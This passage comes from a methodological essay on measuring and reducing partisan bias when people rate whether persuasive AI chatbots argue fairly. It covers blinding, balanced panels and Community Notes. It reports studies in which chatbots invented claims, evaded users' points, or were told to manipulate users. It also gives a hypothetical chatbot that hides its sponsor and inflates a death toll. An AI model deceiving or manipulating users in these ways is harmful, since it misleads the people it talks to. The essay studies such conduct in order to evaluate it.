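Some assessors will guess the purpose anyway, and may even out their scores to avoid looking partisan. Researchers can mix in conversations with no political sides, such as one about choosing a phone, and ask at the end what people thought the experiment was about. They can also separately analyze the first conversation each assessor rated, when she had not yet seen enough to notice a pattern. If the congruence gap falls from 1.2 points on the first conversation to 0.6 on the eighth, assessors may have guessed the purpose, or they may have grown tired and stopped using the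 whole scale.

### Breaking down the ratings

Suppose the assessors give the average ratings below, where 7 means completely fair. "Left assessors" are people who hold the left-wing position on the topic, whatever party they support.

| | Left-directed transcripts | Right-directed transcripts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left assessors | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Right assessors | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

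The two congruent ratings (5.6 and 5.0) average 5.3, and the two incongruent ratings (4.4 and 4.2) average 4.3, so the congruence gap is 1.0. On average, left-directed transcripts also score 0.2 points higher than right-directed ones, and left assessors rate transcripts 0.4 points higher than right assessors do.

A statistical model divides each rating into the same parts:

rating = average + direction effect + assessor-side effect + congruence effect + assessor term + topic term + error

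Each effect is half the corresponding difference, because the model adds it in one case and subtracts it in the other. For left assessors reading left-directed transcripts, the average plus the three effects is 4.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 5.6. For the same assessors reading right-directed transcripts, the sum is 4.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 4.4.

The assessor term allows for people who give everything a 6, and the topic term allows for topics on which every conversation seems a little unfair. Both are random terms, which means we treat the assessors and topics as samples from a larger population. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr included a random term for each policy in their analysis. The congruence effect should also be free to vary between topics, since people may be very biased about guns and hardly biased about rent control.

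That variation makes an estimate from a few topics imprecise, however many assessors take part. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the congruence gap, assuming that half the ratings are congruent, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the true gap has a standard deviation of 0.4 across topics. Ditto and colleagues' range of likely effects implies roughly that much variation between studies, though the studies differed in more than their topics.

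| Total ratings | 4 topics | 16 topics | 60 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±0.49 | ±0.35 | ±0.31 |
| 1,600 | ±0.42 | ±0.25 | ±0.18 |

On these assumptions, 400 ratings spread over 16 topics give a better estimate than 1,600 ratings spread over four. The margins of error for four topics are probably too narrow, because researchers would also have to estimate the variation between topics from only four examples. Robinson and colleagues collected 9,702 judgments, but all their debates were about the same broad question, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to other questions.

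### Is one side more biased than the other?

Left assessors in the example favour their own side by 1.2 points and right assessors favour theirs by 0.8. The left's larger gap could reflect greater bias, but the left-directed chatbots may also have behaved better. Better conduct by those chatbots would increase left assessors' preference for their own side and reduce right assessors' preference for theirs. The same four averages fit all the explanations in this table, and many others.

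| How much better the left-directed chatbots behaved | Left assessors' bias | Right assessors' bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 points | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 points | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The 0.2-point direction difference could therefore come from a real difference in conduct, with equal bias on both sides, or entirely from unequal bias. The average bias is 1.0 in every row, and that figure is reliable even if the chatbots' conduct differed somewhat, as long as both groups would mark down the same bad behaviour by the same amount.

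Recruiting more assessors wouldn't settle which explanation is right. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem when comparing how well AI models argued each side of an issue. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned the side, so a difference could come from the models or from the people they talked to. Random assignment would have made the two groups comparable, but it can't make two different transcripts equally fair.

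The 0.4-point difference between the groups is ambiguous too. Left assessors may be more generous in general, or the difference could come from partisan bias alone. If every transcript deserved a 4.6, left assessors would be marking their own side up by 1.0 and the other side down by 0.2, while right assessors would be marking their own side up by 0.4 and the other side down by 0.4.

Ratings from people with no position on the topic would help distinguish bias from better conduct. If they also scored left-directed transcripts 0.2 points higher, better conduct in those transcripts would be the likelier explanation, although people with no opinion on gun laws may read less carefully. Edited twins also help, but only if they match closely. A tolerance of 0.4 points, like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, would be too loose to rule out any explanation in the table.

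Researchers who only want to know which of two chatbots persuades more fairly can compare them arguing for the same side. Robinson and colleagues did this for persuasiveness. For almost every pairing of their 22 debaters, they chose three pairs of excerpts with both arguing from the left and three with both arguing from the right, so that a reader's politics wouldn't favour either debater. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers each ranked the debaters almost exactly as the whole sample did. Some of this agreement was automatic, because each group's judgments counted towards the overall ranking, and about half the readers were left-leaning.

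### When an AI argues freely for each side

Edited twins test how assessors treat the same conduct, but chatbots left to argue freely may behave differently on each side. A 2025 study in *Nature* found such a difference in accuracy. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and ran similar experiments during elections in Canada and Poland. They told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to the facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the *Nature* commentary quoted earlier, describes the difference as substantial, although most of the thousands of claims that the researchers checked were accurate.

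To explain the difference, Rand said in an AFP report published by Vanguard that the models probably reflect their training data, and that studies have found right-leaning content on the internet to be less accurate. He also told Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that chatbots start making things up when they run out of accurate evidence. If running out of evidence is an important cause, a chatbot should also make more things up when it argues for a left-wing position with little evidence behind it, and which side's arguments contain more invented claims would depend on the topic.

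Frantzi and colleagues found differences in how a chatbot treated its users in an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Most participants talked aloud with OpenAI's now-retired GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far. The researchers told the model to hold one view in some conversations and the opposite view in others, but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. A second AI then labelled the model's behaviour, and its labels matched human coders' labels about nine times in ten on a test sample.

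| What the model did | Arguing "not far enough" | Arguing "too far" |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced new evidence | 98% | 88% |
| Engaged with the user's reasons | 84.8% | 51.8% |
| Engaged with the reasons of users who disagreed | 82.7% | 24.5% |
| Changed the subject to avoid a point | 27% at most | 55% |
| Used cautious language | 66% at most | 89% |

An assessor who gives the "too far" conversations a lower score because the model ignored the user's reasons may be judging them correctly, even if she is a feminist. Users found the two versions about equally persuasive, although the "not far enough" version moved opinions by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale and the "too far" version by 0.38.

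The difference in engagement almost disappeared when users already agreed with the model, which engaged with their reasons in 95.0% of the "not far enough" conversations and 91.7% of the "too far" ones. Researchers who use free conversations should therefore match the users' starting positions as well as the instructions to the chatbot. Frantzi and colleagues studied only one model and one topic, and they point out that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer than those for "not far enough".

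Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, compared many more topics, but used single replies instead of conversations. Their dataset matches 50 subjects associated with the left to 50 associated with the right, such as labor unions to the Chamber of Commerce, or Bernie Sanders to Donald Trump. They asked models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, with five wordings for each claim, which produced 1,000 pairs of requests. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations.

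An AI judge read both replies in each pair and scored how evenly they treated the two subjects, with 100% meaning no bias in any pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among the commercial models, at 47.4%. These scores measure the size of the imbalance but don't show which side benefited. They suggest that researchers can't get a matched pair just by asking a model to argue both sides.

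Telling the model to be even-handed doesn't fully solve this. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 such instructions, its score for even treatment rose to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Two evasive transcripts might match perfectly but contain very little persuasion for an assessor to judge. Phan and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, to treat both sides alike and still give substantial answers. Its score for even treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. A model trained this way might write better twins, but people would still have to check them.

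Researchers can learn more by having the same assessors rate both edited twins and free conversations, on different topics for each person. If left-directed transcripts score 0.2 points higher than right-directed ones among the twins and 0.7 points higher among the free conversations, the extra 0.5 probably comes from the chatbot's conduct, since the same people rated both.

### Topics without a mirror image

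Some topics don't have two opposite sides that a chatbot could defend in the same way. Phan and colleagues' dataset of 50 pairs, for example, matches empathy with logic and drag shows with beauty pageants. A reader can value both empathy and logic, so praise for one isn't an argument against the other. Even gun control and Second Amendment rights, another of their pairs, aren't exact opposites, because many people support both background checks and a constitutional right to own a gun. A cleaner test would have one chatbot argue for a specific law and the other argue against it.

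Even when both sides argue about a specific abortion law, they have different things to describe. One chatbot might talk about a woman who has to continue a pregnancy against her will, and the other about the death of a fetus. Nobody can judge whether those appeals are equally exaggerated without taking a view on the moral status of a fetus. Researchers could still compare threats and pressure, because a chatbot can word these the same way whichever side it argues.

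The facts may also favour one side. A chatbot arguing that vaccines cause autism can't be as accurate as one arguing that they don't. A researcher could put equally serious errors into both transcripts, but the chatbot with the true conclusion would then behave worse than it needed to. A researcher could also invent the evidence for both sides, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did, and set the debate in a fictional country. Assessors would then have the same facts, but they might care less about the result, so a small gap wouldn't show that they could be fair about gun laws at home.

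## Can assessors be kept from knowing which side is argued?

Assessors who read the whole conversation can usually tell which side the chatbot is arguing. Researchers can easily hide who paid for the chatbot, but almost every reply shows which side it is on, and deleting all the clues also deletes much of what assessors have to judge. Blinding works better when assessors do only part of the job, such as rating the chatbot's tactics, and other people check its facts.

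### Five ways to hide the side

Suppose a group called Parents for Safer Streets runs the gun-control chatbot and has instructed it to win users over to stricter laws and never mention the group. A user says he thinks the present laws are about right. The chatbot replies, "Guns killed 90,000 Americans last year, and the gun lobby wants you to shrug. How would you feel if the next shooting were at your daughter's school?" The official count in this example is 45,000.

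The table runs from the weakest form of blinding to the strongest.

| What the researcher hides | What the assessor reads | What she can no longer judge |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor | The exchange and the instructions, without the group's name | Whether this group has misled people before |
| The instructions as well | The exchange alone | Whether the chatbot was hiding its purpose |
| Names and loaded terms | "[Product] killed 90,000 people last year, and [group] wants you to shrug. How would you feel if the next [incident] were at your daughter's school?" | Whether the figure is right and the group deserves the blame |
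| The real topic | "Lamp oil killed 90,000 Ruritanians last year, and the oil lobby wants you to shrug. How would you feel if the next fire were at your daughter's school?" | Whether the chatbot exaggerated the danger of guns |
| Everything except the tactics | "The persuader cited a death toll, blamed an opposing group and asked the user to imagine harm to his child." | How hard the chatbot pushed, and whether this description is fair |

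Hiding the sponsor removes the least information that an assessor needs. If a chatbot argues for stricter gun laws on behalf of Parents for Safer Streets, she still knows which side it argued, but any dislike of the group can't lower her rating. Researchers can also show her the chatbot's instructions with placeholders, such as "Win the user over to [position] and never mention [group]", so that she can see that the chatbot concealed its purpose without learning who the sponsor was.

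Masking names and loaded terms does more damage and may not work. Most readers could guess that the masked product is guns if the text mentions school killings and a lobby. Masking can also hide unfair tactics. If the chatbot had called gun owners "child killers", the assessor would read only "[group]" and miss the insult. A researcher could write "[insulting name for a group]" instead, but would then be deciding for the assessor that the name was insulting.

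Moving the argument from guns to lamp oil preserves the wording of the tactics, but the assessor is judging a different conversation. A school fire may frighten her more or less than a school shooting. She also knows nothing about lamp oil in Ruritania, so the researcher has to supply the facts and decide which ones correspond to the facts about guns.

A bare description of the tactics hides the side best, but whoever writes it has read the original and knows which side is argued. One writer might say that the chatbot "asked the user to imagine harm to his child", and another that it "frightened him with his daughter's death". The verdict could then reflect the writer's politics instead of the assessor's. Descriptions work better for asking whether a tactic is acceptable in general. In the nudge experiments, liberals and conservatives hardly differed on that question when the example had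 no partisan cue.

Tannenbaum and colleagues admit that removing partisan cues is often impractical, since nobody can hide who sponsored a bill. They suggest instead showing people uses of the same method from across the political spectrum, so that people can notice their own preference and discount it. For example, an assessor could read the example about the daughter's school next to the question about an intruder from the chatbot arguing for looser laws. This might make her fairer, but it would hide her bias from researchers trying to measure it.

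### Party labels on political statements

Political scientists have tested whether people classify sentences from election manifestos differently when labels showing who wrote them are hidden. These coders judge what position a sentence takes, not whether it is fair, but knowing who wrote it can also change how they read it.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos. They randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none, and the coders decided whether it was for or against immigration. The table converts the paper's estimates into percentages for a borderline statement, which a coder would call pro-immigration half the time if it had no party label.

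| Party named in the statement | Chance that the coder calls it pro-immigration |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Greens | 74% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 51% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 49% |
| Freedom Party (radical right) | 32% |

The estimates in the appendix show that the Freedom Party's label made statements seem more hostile to immigration, although the abstract reports the opposite.

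The labels of the two mainstream parties made no detectable difference. Coders probably had firmer expectations about the Greens and the Freedom Party on this issue. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also suggest that coders rely on party labels when a statement is ambiguous. A coder of any political persuasion could reasonably use the party's known views to interpret a vague sentence, so this reliance need not be partisan bias. Hiding the label removes that useful information along with any prejudice.

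Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-Sourced Text Analysis*, tested whether seeing a manifesto's title changes how people code its sentences. Six experts, including three of the researchers, and 30 master's students coded 120 sentences from British manifestos several times each, sometimes with the title and sometimes without. The researchers report a "mild but significant" tendency to place Conservative sentences further to the right when the title was visible.

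Their estimates for economic policy suggest a slightly different pattern. Seeing the title hardly changed where coders placed Conservative sentences, but led them to place Labour and Liberal Democrat sentences further left. Either way, the parties looked further apart.

Seeing the title also led coders to find policies that weren't there. When a sentence concerned neither economic nor social policy, the odds that coders would call it economic were about 3.3 times as high if they could see the title. An assessor who knows that an advocacy group runs a chatbot may similarly find a manipulative tactic in a harmless remark, although coding a sentence's topic is much simpler than recognising manipulation.

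Hiding the source of manifesto sentences made little difference overall to where experts placed the parties. Experts coded 18 whole manifestos from beginning to end, and later coded the same sentences in random order without being told where they came from. The two sets of party positions correlated at 0.98 for both economic and social policy. This is reassuring for ranking manifestos from left to right, but less so for comparing how assessors treat two sides, because the correlation can stay near 1 even if knowing the source leads experts to place every party further from the centre.

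### News articles without the outlet's name

Rating how much you trust a news article is closer to judging its legitimacy than coding its position is. Gallup and the Knight Foundation built a website where some readers could see who had published an article and others couldn't. According to *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018), showing the source lowered readers' trust, but only for some outlets. When readers could see the source, their ratings depended heavily on their party.

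According to an article archived by News Sniffer, a website that tracks changes to news stories, Republicans trusted articles from outlets seen as left-leaning, such as the *New York Times* and Vox, more when they didn't know the source. Democrats likewise rated Fox News higher when they didn't know the source. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2021), a follow-up during the 2020 presidential campaign, found that readers again judged content more by its source than by what it said.

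These readers could still see the articles' arguments and any slant in them, so hiding the name alone can reduce hostility towards the other side. But readers who trust an article more don't necessarily judge it better. If an outlet often makes things up, a reader who knows its name has good reason to doubt an article she can't check. She has the same reason to doubt an advocacy group with a record of inventing statistics, so somebody other than the blinded assessor should know who ran the chatbot.

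### Clues in the conversation itself

A news report can describe a new gun law without taking a side, but a chatbot trying to change someone's mind about it has to argue for one. Deleting the chatbot's replies would not hide its side, because the user's messages also show it. If the user says at the start that the present laws are about right and by the end wants stricter ones, a reader can work out that the chatbot argued for stricter laws.

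*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* suggests that people easily recognise which side an argument takes. Five members of the research team labelled 100 AI-written arguments without knowing which side the AI had been told to take, and identified the side correctly in 96% of cases. The appendix calls the checks "planned", but the paper reports the percentages as results.

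That figure comes from an easy test. Each argument was a single sentence, and the instructions told the AI to accept or reject a political proposition directly. The researchers had also checked that the arguments took the intended side. The result shows that people can identify a plainly stated position. It doesn't show that they could identify one after careful masking. Sentences in a real conversation may be vaguer, but a conversation also contains many more of them.

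Hiding the position wouldn't necessarily hide the persuader's politics. The same team members also judged whether each argument came from the radical left, left, centre, right or radical right, and they were correct 92% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. They couldn't rely on the position alone, because the AI had written arguments for and against every proposition from all five points of view. For example, someone on the left might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and someone on the right because the state is overreaching. If a researcher replaced "tax increase" with "[policy]", the reasons would still suggest the speaker's politics.

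The political vocabulary in the Austrian statements is just as revealing. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's list includes "Migrants are part of our society" and a demand to abolish the special rights of Turkish citizens immediately. Most Austrians could guess which of these came from the Greens without seeing a party label. Benoit and colleagues remark that a coder who can't tell which party wrote a manifesto might reasonably be considered unqualified.

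### Rating tactics and checking facts separately

Masking can make a dishonest chatbot look as good as an honest one. Suppose two chatbots give the same reply, except that one correctly reports 45,000 deaths and the other says 90,000. After a researcher replaces both figures with "[number]", the replies are identical, and a blinded assessor will give them the same score. If chatbots on one side make more false claims, as in the election experiments by Rand and colleagues, blinding will hide that difference from assessors.

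Omissions are even harder to judge. An assessor who doesn't know that the subject is guns can't notice that the chatbot never mentioned self-defence. Removing context can also make people misread what remains. In the British experiment, the odds that coders would overlook a sentence's economic content fell by about half when they also saw the two sentences before and after it. Those sentences would also have given them more clues about the party.

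One solution is to divide the work between people who know the topic and people who don't:

1. Before reading any transcript, fact-checkers list the main facts that a fair conversation about gun laws would mention, whichever side the persuader took.
2. They read the full transcript, check every factual claim and record which of the listed facts are missing.
3. An editor masks the transcript and adds their findings in neutral words, such as "[Product] killed 90,000 people last year [twice the official count]".
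4. Blinded assessors read the masked version and rate the threats, pressure, insults and deception.

Listing the important facts in advance stops the checkers from deciding that a fact is important only after they see which chatbot left it out. Checking every claim matters too, because a checker who chose which claims to investigate might choose mostly those she disliked. The checkers still know which side is argued, so their politics could affect the list, but they have much less freedom in judging whether a figure matches the official count.

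Researchers should report the tactical rating and the factual findings separately. An average could give the same score to a chatbot that politely invents statistics and one that rudely tells the truth, so someone who wants to fix a chatbot wouldn't know which fault it has.

The Swift Boat experiment, in which a factual correction narrowed the gap between Republicans and Democrats, offers some indirect support for the division. Assessors might therefore disagree less if they received a factual finding with the transcript instead of relying on their own beliefs.

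The main study by Benoit and colleagues also suggests that people can code a text usefully when they see only a small, anonymous part of it. About 1,500 online workers coded single sentences, each with two sentences of context on either side. The researchers combined more than 215,000 of these judgments into positions for whole manifestos, then compared the positions with surveys of political scientists. On economic policy, the workers' positions correlated with the surveys at 0.91, the same as those from expert coders. On social policy, the correlation was 0.74 for the workers and 0.82 for the experts.

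Fairness is harder to judge sentence by sentence than economic policy is. "Have you thought about your daughter?" is an innocent question the first time a chatbot asks it, but may be bullying the fifth time, after the user has asked it to stop. Assessors therefore need to read the whole masked conversation, even though a longer text gives them more chances to guess which side the chatbot argued.

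The question about the daughter's school is hard to assign to either group, because the blinded assessor lacks the facts to judge whether it exaggerates the risk. If the checkers added the actual risk of a school shooting, she would know the topic and probably the side. A note such as "[the actual risk is very low]" would reveal less, but the checkers would then have decided what counts as low. For a complaint like this, researchers may have to accept the judgment of people who know which side is argued.

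### Asking assessors to guess

Researchers can check how well the masking worked by asking assessors, after they have given their ratings, which side the chatbot argued for. Assessors should have to choose a side, because those with only a hunch might otherwise answer "don't know". Half the transcripts should argue for each side. If 70% argued for the left, an assessor who always guessed "left" would be right 70% of the time without noticing anything.

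Suppose a share k of assessors can tell which side is being argued, and the rest guess at random. The share of correct guesses is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the share of correct guesses, minus 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the 1.0-point congruence gap from the earlier example would remain, assuming that assessors who can tell the side show the full gap and the others show none.

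| Correct guesses | Assessors who can tell the side | Remaining congruence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 96% | 92% | 0.9 |

Masking that leaves 75% of guesses correct would therefore remove only about half the bias. Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often assessors guess correctly. With 100 guesses, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction, and it is larger if all the guesses concern the same few transcripts, because one revealing phrase could affect dozens of guesses.

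Assessors' guesses about the side may also depend on their ratings. An assessor who thought the chatbot behaved badly might assume it was arguing for the side they oppose. Similarly, patients in drug trials who feel better may conclude that they received the real drug. To avoid this problem, researchers can ask a separate group to read the masked transcripts and guess the side without rating anything. They can also ask these readers which words gave the side away, and mask those words before the main experiment.

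A result near 50% could also mean that people weren't reading carefully. Including a few unmasked transcripts would reveal this, because nearly everyone who reads them should get the side right.

The guessing test measures whether assessors know the side, but not whether knowing it changes their verdicts. To measure that, researchers can randomly give some assessors full transcripts and others masked ones, then compare the congruence gaps. If the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.3, masking has reduced the disagreement between the two sides. But some of that disagreement may have been reasonable, because masking also stops assessors from using what they know about guns.

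Masking could also shrink the gap by leaving assessors unable to tell good conduct from bad, so that they give everything a 4. Researchers should therefore include conversations that differ in how fairly the chatbot behaved. The DeepMind experiment produced suitable ones, because researchers told the chatbot to manipulate in some conversations and not to deceive in others. If blinded assessors rate both kinds of conversation the same, the masking has hidden the manipulation as well as the side being argued.

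## Does a politically balanced panel cancel the bias?

A politically balanced panel cancels the bias in the average rating only if the two camps are equally biased. Even then, balancing the panel doesn't reduce the disagreement between the camps, and the verdict can depend on how researchers combine the ratings.

### Changing the panel without changing a rating

In the swapped-direction example, left assessors gave left-directed transcripts an average of 5.6 and right-directed ones 4.4, while right assessors gave left-directed transcripts 4.2 and right-directed ones 5.0. If 80% of the panel is on the left, its average for left-directed transcripts is 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 5.32. The table shows the same calculation for other panels, with a pass mark of 4.5.

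| Left assessors on the panel | Left-directed transcripts | Right-directed transcripts | Difference | Which pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.46 | 4.46 | 1.0 | Left only |
| 80% | 5.32 | 4.52 | 0.8 | Both |
| 50% | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.2 | Both |
| 20% | 4.48 | 4.88 | −0.4 | Right only |

Each assessor's rating is the same in every row. A researcher could therefore make the right-wing chatbot fail just by recruiting assessors from a mostly left-wing website.

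Balancing the panel reduces the difference from 0.8 to 0.2, but the remaining 0.2 could come from unequal bias rather than better conduct. If it does, a panel with 40% left assessors would remove the difference by giving both kinds of transcript a score of 4.76. However, researchers can't know the right proportion without already knowing how fair the chatbots were.

Researchers who have recruited 80 left assessors and 20 right assessors can still give the two camps equal weight by averaging each camp separately and then averaging the two results. The result is less precise than one from an evenly split panel of 100, because half of it depends on 20 people. If ratings vary equally within each camp, it is only as precise as the result from a balanced panel of 64.

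The balanced average of 4.9 for left-directed transcripts also hides a 1.4-point disagreement between the camps. Researchers should therefore publish each camp's average next to the combined one.

### Should both camps have to approve?

Suppose a transcript passes only if each camp gives it at least 4.5. Left-directed and right-directed transcripts both passed under the balanced average, but both fail under this rule because right assessors give left-directed transcripts 4.2 and left assessors give right-directed ones 4.4.

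Averaging the two camps' ratings lets one camp's approval make up for the other's objections. A transcript that gets 7 from supporters and 2 from opponents averages 4.5 and passes. That is sensible if bias pushed the two ratings equally far in opposite directions, but not if the opponents noticed a threat that the supporters overlooked.

Requiring both camps to approve assumes that people can recognise fair persuasion even when they dislike the cause. The rule prevents one camp from outvoting the other, but it sets a higher standard for divisive topics. With a congruence gap of 1.0, opponents' ratings are typically about half a point below the balanced average, so a transcript needs a balanced average of about 5.0 to pass. If the gap were 1.6 for gun control and 0.4 for rent control, the required averages would be about 5.3 and 4.7. A chatbot could then behave equally well on both topics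 but pass only on rent control.

Failing this test can mean that only one camp thought the chatbot was unfair. Researchers can separate these cases by using three verdicts: "fair" if both camps give at least 4.5, "unfair" if neither does, and "disputed" otherwise. Both kinds of transcript in the example are disputed. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot might treat a disputed verdict as a reason to wait, while a regulator deciding whether to fine the company might require both camps to call the chatbot unfair.

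Researchers can also count approvals instead of averaging scores. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a statement's "bridging score" as the lower of two opposing groups' approval rates. If 80% of left assessors and 45% of right assessors called a chatbot fair, its score would be 45%. The study found no stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to score higher in four datasets from Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. This is some evidence that the rule does not reward vague language.

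### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

The best evidence for balanced panels comes from judgments of accuracy. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fact-checkers to research 207 articles, chosen mostly because Facebook's algorithms had flagged them as possibly misleading or because many people had shared them. The researchers also asked 1,128 Americans to rate 20 articles each from the headline and opening alone.

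The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles. When the crowd could see who had published each article, the average rating from a balanced group of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. With 22 people, it was 0.66.

That comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings. A correlation of 0.66 with the average implies roughly 0.57 with an individual fact-checker. The crowd therefore did nearly as well as another professional, which is impressive for people who read only a headline and a few lines.

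Political balance doesn't seem to have caused this success. A crowd of Democrats alone agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as a balanced crowd did, and needed roughly half as many people to match how well the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less. Averaging many ratings helped by removing random mistakes, while balance mainly made the result harder to dismiss as liberal. The fact-checkers may also have had political leanings, in which case agreeing with them isn't quite the same as being accurate.

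The crowd did best when the answer was clear. On articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, a large enough crowd rated a true article above an untrue one at least 90% of the time. Where the fact-checkers disagreed, this fell to between 74% and 78%. A dispute over whether a chatbot exaggerated the danger to a child is more like the articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed.

Allen and colleagues expect partisan bias to be roughly equal on both sides and therefore to cancel out in a balanced crowd. That may be true across many articles, but on a single issue one side can be more biased than the other, as in the gun-control study by Kahan, Peters and colleagues.

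Two American companies, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, use politically mixed panels to rate news outlets. Ad Fontes has left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate articles, while AllSides uses mixed editorial panels and surveys that hide the publisher's name. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.744 between Ad Fontes' bias ratings of news outlets and the inferred politics of the people who cited those outlets when correcting posts on X. This is some indirect evidence that a mixed panel can place outlets from left to right, but not that it can judge whether they treat their readers fairly.

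### Community Notes

The corrections in that comparison came from Community Notes, the largest system that tries to reward agreement between political opponents. Volunteers on X write notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally showed a note to the public if a large enough majority of raters found it helpful. In February 2022, it began looking instead for agreement among raters who usually disagree.

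X doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. It infers their positions from their past ratings, using a model that predicts each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The model can also reproduce the four averages from the swapped-direction example. If left assessors have a position of +1 and right assessors −1, and differences in leniency are ignored, left-directed transcripts have a position of +0.7 and a score of 4.9 before position is taken into account. Left assessors then give them an average of 4.9 + 0.7 = 5.6, and right assessors 4.9 − 0.7 = 4.2. The 4.9 is the balanced average, and it stays the same if more left assessors join the panel.

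X's method is therefore closer to a balanced average with a high pass mark than to a strict veto for each camp. It does add some protection against one-sided support. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), the software penalises large values for a note's helpfulness five times as heavily as large values for its position. If only one side has praised a note, the model therefore tends to attribute the praise to shared politics. X also rejects notes whose positions are too far from the middle.

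The result is that most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined notes that called a post misleading and found that X had shown 12.0% to the public and judged 2.8% unhelpful. The other 85.2% had no verdict. Notes about elections were less likely to appear than other notes from the same period:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
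| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Many of the missing election notes were accurate, though some may have been wrong or badly written. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how people use the system in different languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on notes that correctly debunked election misinformation. X never published 74% of them. X can also be slow to publish notes. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that only 10% of a sample of popular false claims about two hurricanes received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. Researchers testing a chatbot can wait longer for a verdict, but a lack of agreement doesn't prove that the chatbot was unfair.

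Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the switch to see whether the new rule changed how people rated. Volunteers split less cleanly into two opposing groups after the switch (a measure of the split fell from 0.740 to 0.649), but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators rated a sample of 160 notes and found the later ones more helpful on average, although the difference could be due to chance (p = .155). Other changes at X could explain some of these results.

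Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra negativity may arise because volunteers earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match X's eventual verdict. Spotting an obvious flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues' argument that consensus systems push people with minority views towards the majority. Researchers should therefore avoid paying assessors for matching the panel's verdict. They should also avoid telling assessors that each camp has a veto, because some may use it against the other side.

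A more serious weakness is that volunteers choose which notes to rate and how many. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were the most politically polarised. When they reran X's published software without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had qualified for display no longer did. A chatbot study can avoid this problem by assigning transcripts at random and having every assessor rate the same number.

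### Should assessors talk to each other?

Discussion could help a panel by spreading information. If an opponent of stricter gun laws discovers that the chatbot invented its figure for firearm deaths, the supporters should know too. But assessors may also change their ratings just to fit in.

Experiments on factual questions give some reason for optimism. *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) studied whether exchanging information makes politically like-minded groups more extreme and less accurate. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, the exchange made them more accurate and less polarised. Becker cautions that participants had a motive to be accurate, and that groups trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. Fairness ratings usually have no answer key, so assessors are harder to reward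 for being right.

Whether social influence helps also depends on how far it is concentrated in a few people and on how the group's first estimates are distributed, according to a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020, *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*). For example, if one confident assessor gives a transcript a 7 and everyone else moves halfway towards her, an average of 4.9 rises to almost 6.

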